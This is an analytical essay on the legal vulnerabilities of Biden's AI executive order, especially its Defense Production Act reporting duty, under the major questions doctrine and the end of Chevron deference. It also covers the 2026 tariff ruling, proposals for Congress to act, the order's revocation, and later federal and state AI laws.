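In his sixth warning, about the courts, Gavoor wrote that when the government chose to enforce its AI policies, it would face a "regulatory speed limit" on using "old statutes to do new and bold things". He gave two reasons, both about how judges read statutes: the major questions doctrine and the possible end of Chevron deference. Both mattered for the reporting duty, though probably less than his warning implies.

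### How a challenge would have reached a court

A company can't normally sue over an executive order just because it objects to the policy. It has to show an injury, and an instruction to write a report injures nobody outside the government. Companies therefore usually challenge something an agency does under the order, such as issuing a rule or imposing a fine. The judge then decides whether a statute authorizes the agency's act. A company could also refuse to comply and argue in its defense that the agency lacked statutory authority.

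Sometimes an order affects people directly enough for them to challenge it at once. In 2021 several states sued over Biden's order requiring federal contractors to follow COVID-19 safeguards, which came to include vaccination. In *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), a federal appeals court upheld an injunction against the vaccination requirement, but only for the parties to the case.

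The reporting duty had few potential challengers. In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2024) thought that only a company covered by the Commerce Department's proposed rule was likely to be able to sue. The leading developers that commented on the proposal did not object to mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic wanted to report twice a year instead of quarterly, and OpenAI wanted the department to collect only standardized information relevant to national security. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, objected in principle, but it did not develop AI and so had nothing to report.

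### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court first used that name in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to base limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction", which the agency took to mean it could shift electricity generation away from coal across the country. The Court rejected this reading. According to Justia's *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), it noted that the EPA had no traditional expertise in electricity transmission and that Congress had repeatedly turned down a similar program.

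A year later, in *Biden v. Nebraska*, the Court considered a law that let the education secretary "waive or modify" student aid rules in an emergency. The administration had used it to cancel about $430 billion of student debt, and the Court held that the law did not authorize the cancellation. In both cases the wording allowed the government's reading, but the Court would not infer so large a power from such general words.

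The major questions doctrine applies to fewer cases than Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* suggests when it calls the doctrine a "shark in the water" for AI policy. In Notice & Comment's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, Max Sarinsky concludes that for most justices the doctrine applies only if the government claims a power that is new, transforms the agency's role and has great economic and political significance.

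The reporting duty was only partly new. According to Bullock, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which proposed the rule, had assessed the AI industry once before, in 1994. That was a single survey, but the proposed reports would have continued indefinitely, and the bureau could have asked about topics it hadn't listed.

The other two conditions are harder to meet, since the rule involved no licensing. Bullock describes the work as sending "an e-mail or two" every few months. That understates the effort of answering the questions, but a realistic cost would still be tiny compared with $430 billion. AI as a whole may well be vastly significant, but judges consider the significance of the power the government is claiming. Otherwise almost any request to a large bank for information would raise a major question.

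*Georgia v. President* is probably the best precedent for critics of the reporting duty. The statute in that case let the president issue policies that he "considers necessary" to carry out a law on government purchasing. The judges still held that he probably could not use it to require vaccinations, because nothing in the law's specific provisions resembled such a rule. Section 705 of the DPA also leaves a lot to the president's judgment, but it explicitly mentions reports.

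Gavoor's warning applies better to the plan for mandatory AI safety rules in critical infrastructure. If an agency had used a decades-old statute to tell every power company how to run its AI systems, it would have been claiming a newer kind of authority that imposed higher costs.

The doctrine could also complicate other uses of the DPA. Ward (2025), in *Is Mobilization a Major Question?*, imagines a president ordering weapons manufacturers to put new systems ahead of existing contracts. Ward, a Pentagon official who works on the defense industry, argues that the Supreme Court has recently found wording as broad as the act's unclear, and that hardly any court decisions address the act's limits. He worries less about losing such a case than about spending years in court while the weapons go unbuilt. This is an example of what Gavoor meant by a speed limit, though it concerns contracts worth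 billions of dollars.

### Chevron deference and its end

Chevron deference takes its name from a 1984 case about what counted as a "stationary source" of air pollution. The EPA treated a whole plant as one source, so a company could add equipment without a new permit if the plant's total emissions did not rise. As Mulvey and Pepson (2026), in *A New Age Dawns on First Street*, explain, the Supreme Court told judges to proceed in two steps:

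1. If Congress has clearly answered the question, follow its answer.
2. If the statute is silent or ambiguous, accept the agency's reading as long as it is a permissible one.

The Court overruled Chevron in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024. Judges now have to find the best reading of a statute themselves. They should respect the agency's view but no longer have to accept it. Mulvey was lead counsel in the case and openly welcomes the result.

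Gavoor mentioned the possible end of *Chevron* in both May and November 2023. The Court did end it, but it had already agreed to hear *Loper Bright*, so administrative lawyers were generally watching for that outcome.

Suppose an AI company had argued that its red-teaming results had nothing to do with administering the DPA. Before *Loper Bright*, the Commerce Department could have defended its demand for them by showing that its reading of an ambiguous phrase was reasonable. Afterward, it would have had to persuade the judge that its reading was the best one. But *Loper Bright* still allows Congress to give officials discretion, and section 705 does so expressly. The judge would then have to decide where that discretion ends, so *Loper Bright* would have weakened the department's position less than that of an agency relying on a single ambiguous word.

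Most of the order did not depend on Chevron. In FedScoop's *Chevron's downfall highlights need for clear artificial intelligence laws*, Kenneth Bamberger, a law professor at Berkeley, points out that agencies were mainly writing reports and guidelines, which are not binding and would not have received Chevron deference. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center adds that the AI Initiative Act of 2020 already covered most of the work of the government's new AI Safety Institute and its pilot program for research computing.

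Divyansh Kaushik told FedScoop that the reporting duty was more open to challenge, and cited an op-ed in which Senator Ted Cruz and former senator Phil Gramm urged courts and Congress to correct Biden's use of the DPA. Mittelsteadt disagreed. He thought it "crystal clear" that the president could demand information about the defense industrial base, and that one could easily argue that AI models were part of it. Mercatus, a free-market research center, also published Mehra's case against the duty, so its experts were divided.

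Cary Coglianese of the University of Pennsylvania predicted that agency lawyers would advise more caution and that officials would therefore propose less ambitious rules. This caution would slow regulation even without lawsuits, and outsiders would rarely be able to detect it.

### What the 2026 tariff ruling changed

Congress gave the powers in section 705 to the president, who can delegate them to an agency. Some lawyers argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply to such powers, because voters can hold a president accountable more easily than an agency. The issue reached the Supreme Court in a case about tariffs.

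In 2025 Trump had declared emergencies over illegal drugs and the trade deficit, and imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) ruled by six votes to three that the act's power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. The justices split three ways over the doctrine:

| Justices | Were the tariffs lawful? | View of the major questions doctrine |
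|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | It applies, and the president lacked clear authorization |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Unnecessary, because ordinary interpretation gives the answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | It has no place in foreign affairs, and Congress had been clear anyway |

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion is binding only where a majority joined it. A majority did not join his discussion of the doctrine, so the Court still has not held that the doctrine limits the president.

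Roberts nevertheless rejected two arguments that a president might make for a broad reading of the DPA. He saw no reason to exempt emergency statutes from the major questions doctrine, and he rejected a foreign affairs exception, at least for tariffs. "There is no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine," he wrote. But he accepted that Congress may want presidents to have flexibility in national security. He also relied heavily on the fact that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and a reporting requirement raises no revenue.

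If the same nine justices had heard a case about section 705, its critics could have counted on at most three who were clearly willing to use the doctrine against a president. The three dissenters might have joined them if they saw the DPA as a domestic statute. Ward had already asked whether compulsory action against a large American company would clearly fall under foreign relations or national security, and the tariff case did not settle that question.

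The ruling is more helpful to another part of Biden's order, the plan to have cloud companies report foreign customers who train large AI models. Biden based that plan on the same emergency powers act that Trump used for the tariffs. According to the Congressional Research Service, the majority said the act's other powers suit "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". Asking American cloud companies about their foreign customers seems close to that description.

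### What Gavoor wanted from Congress

A clear statute would have removed most of these doubts, and Gavoor had called for one before Biden signed the order. His article in The Hill, *A tale of two AI futures*, responded to two Senate hearings on 16 May 2023. One, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified, was about regulating AI companies. The other was about the government's own use of AI.

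Gavoor thought some federal regulation was necessary because the market alone would not solve the problems AI would cause. Since Chevron might soon be overturned, he wanted Congress to expressly give any AI regulator its powers. Senators had discussed either a new agency or a stronger Federal Trade Commission (FTC). He preferred a new agency because he thought strengthening the FTC would make the issue needlessly partisan.

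Gavoor argued that Congress should not give lasting authority to the new agency, whose government experts "simply do not exist right now". He proposed a "biannual reauthorization requirement" and regular reports to Congress. "Biannual" strictly means twice a year, but he probably meant every two years, since seeking reauthorization every six months would leave the agency little time for other work. He wanted Congress to keep passing "soft-touch and narrow legislation" instead of one expansive statute.

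This plan would have dealt with the legal problem well. Its weakness is political. Gavoor himself observed in The Hill that Congress rarely passes frequent laws on the same subject. The DPA's lapse in 2025 is an example of the risk. An AI agency on a two-year schedule could lose its powers in a budget dispute unrelated to AI. But the deadline would also force Congress to review the law, which is valuable for a technology that changes so quickly.

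Other lawyers wanted Congress to give a regulator more discretion. Edmond (2025), in *Autopsy of a Doctrine*, proposed writing something like Chevron deference into the statute of a future AI agency. Ellen Goodman of Rutgers Law School told FedScoop that lawmakers would probably want agencies to keep updating the definitions of AI systems. If a statute fixed a computing threshold like the order's, the number could quickly become too low or miss the models that matter, and under Gavoor's plan Congress itself would have to correct it. Kaushik doubted that Congress knew enough about the technology to write such detailed laws, and suggested reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, its former advisory body on technology, which lost its funding in 1995.

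### Did the order let Congress off the hook?

In his November commentary, Gavoor added that the order could politicize "the somewhat bipartisan AI waters in Congress" and "relieve some pressure on Congress to act". If the president appears to be dealing with a problem, members of Congress have less reason to take on a difficult bill.

AI policy did become more partisan, with Republicans attacking the order and later revoking it. It is hard to know how much the order itself caused this, because Republicans were likely to oppose any AI policy from a Democratic president. Bipartisan work also continued, including a House task force that published a report on AI in December 2024.

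The claim about pressure has less support. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Representative Connolly did not expect Congress to act with or without the order, because "this is not a serious Congress". If he was right, the order did not prevent any legislation. Brookings had been more hopeful, citing serious questions and bipartisan approaches in Congress, so legislation was at least conceivable in 2023.

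If Biden's order had been an important reason for Congress not to act, revoking it should have made a federal law more likely. During 2025, however, Republican leaders put much of their effort into stopping states from regulating AI. Congress dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill that summer, and LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (2025) describes another attempt in November, through the annual defense bill. This is only a rough test, since control of the White House and the Senate had also changed, but it suggests that Congress had bigger obstacles than the order. Gavoor had claimed only that the order would relieve "some" pressure, which may be true but is almost impossible to measure.

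### The revocation

The order ended without a court ruling when Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, along with many of Biden's other policies. Gavoor did not predict this in his 2023 commentary. Bullock mentioned the possibility in October 2024, when he wrote that the reporting requirements would remain unless the next administration changed course.

Revocation canceled Biden's instructions to agencies but did not automatically undo the work they had finished. Three days later, according to King & Spalding's *Trump Administration Early Executive Orders Signal Shift in AI Policy* (2025), Trump signed a second order telling senior officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Trump also told the White House budget office to revise its two memos on how agencies use and buy AI.

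Trump at first left in place two other Biden orders, issued in January 2025 on AI infrastructure and on cybersecurity, as the law firm Wiley noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025). Programs authorized by statute were safer than those that existed only because Biden had asked for them, although a president who dislikes a program can usually find ways to shrink it.

### Later orders and state laws

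Trump also used executive orders to make AI policy, including one signed on 11 December 2025 that was aimed mainly at state AI laws. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) explains that a president generally cannot override state laws by himself. Trump instead told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones, and he told agencies to look for federal grants they could withhold from states with such laws. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would displace state rules. If the commission did this under its existing statutes, it would face the same limit on how quickly it could act that Gavoor described for Biden's agencies. Trump issued another AI order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), on 29 September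 2026.

Meanwhile, states passed disclosure laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires them to be reported within 72 hours. An Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

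These laws cover some of the same ground as Biden's reporting duty, but their authority doesn't depend on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute. They can still be challenged on other grounds, such as placing too heavy a burden on commerce between states, though Bullock considers that argument unlikely to succeed against the best-known safety laws.

Congress had passed none of the White House's proposals to override state AI laws by the time of the December 2025 order. New York opened registration for large developers in the fall of 2026, which suggests that its law was still in force. As of 5 December 2026, there was no sign that Congress had passed a general AI law or created the agency Gavoor proposed.
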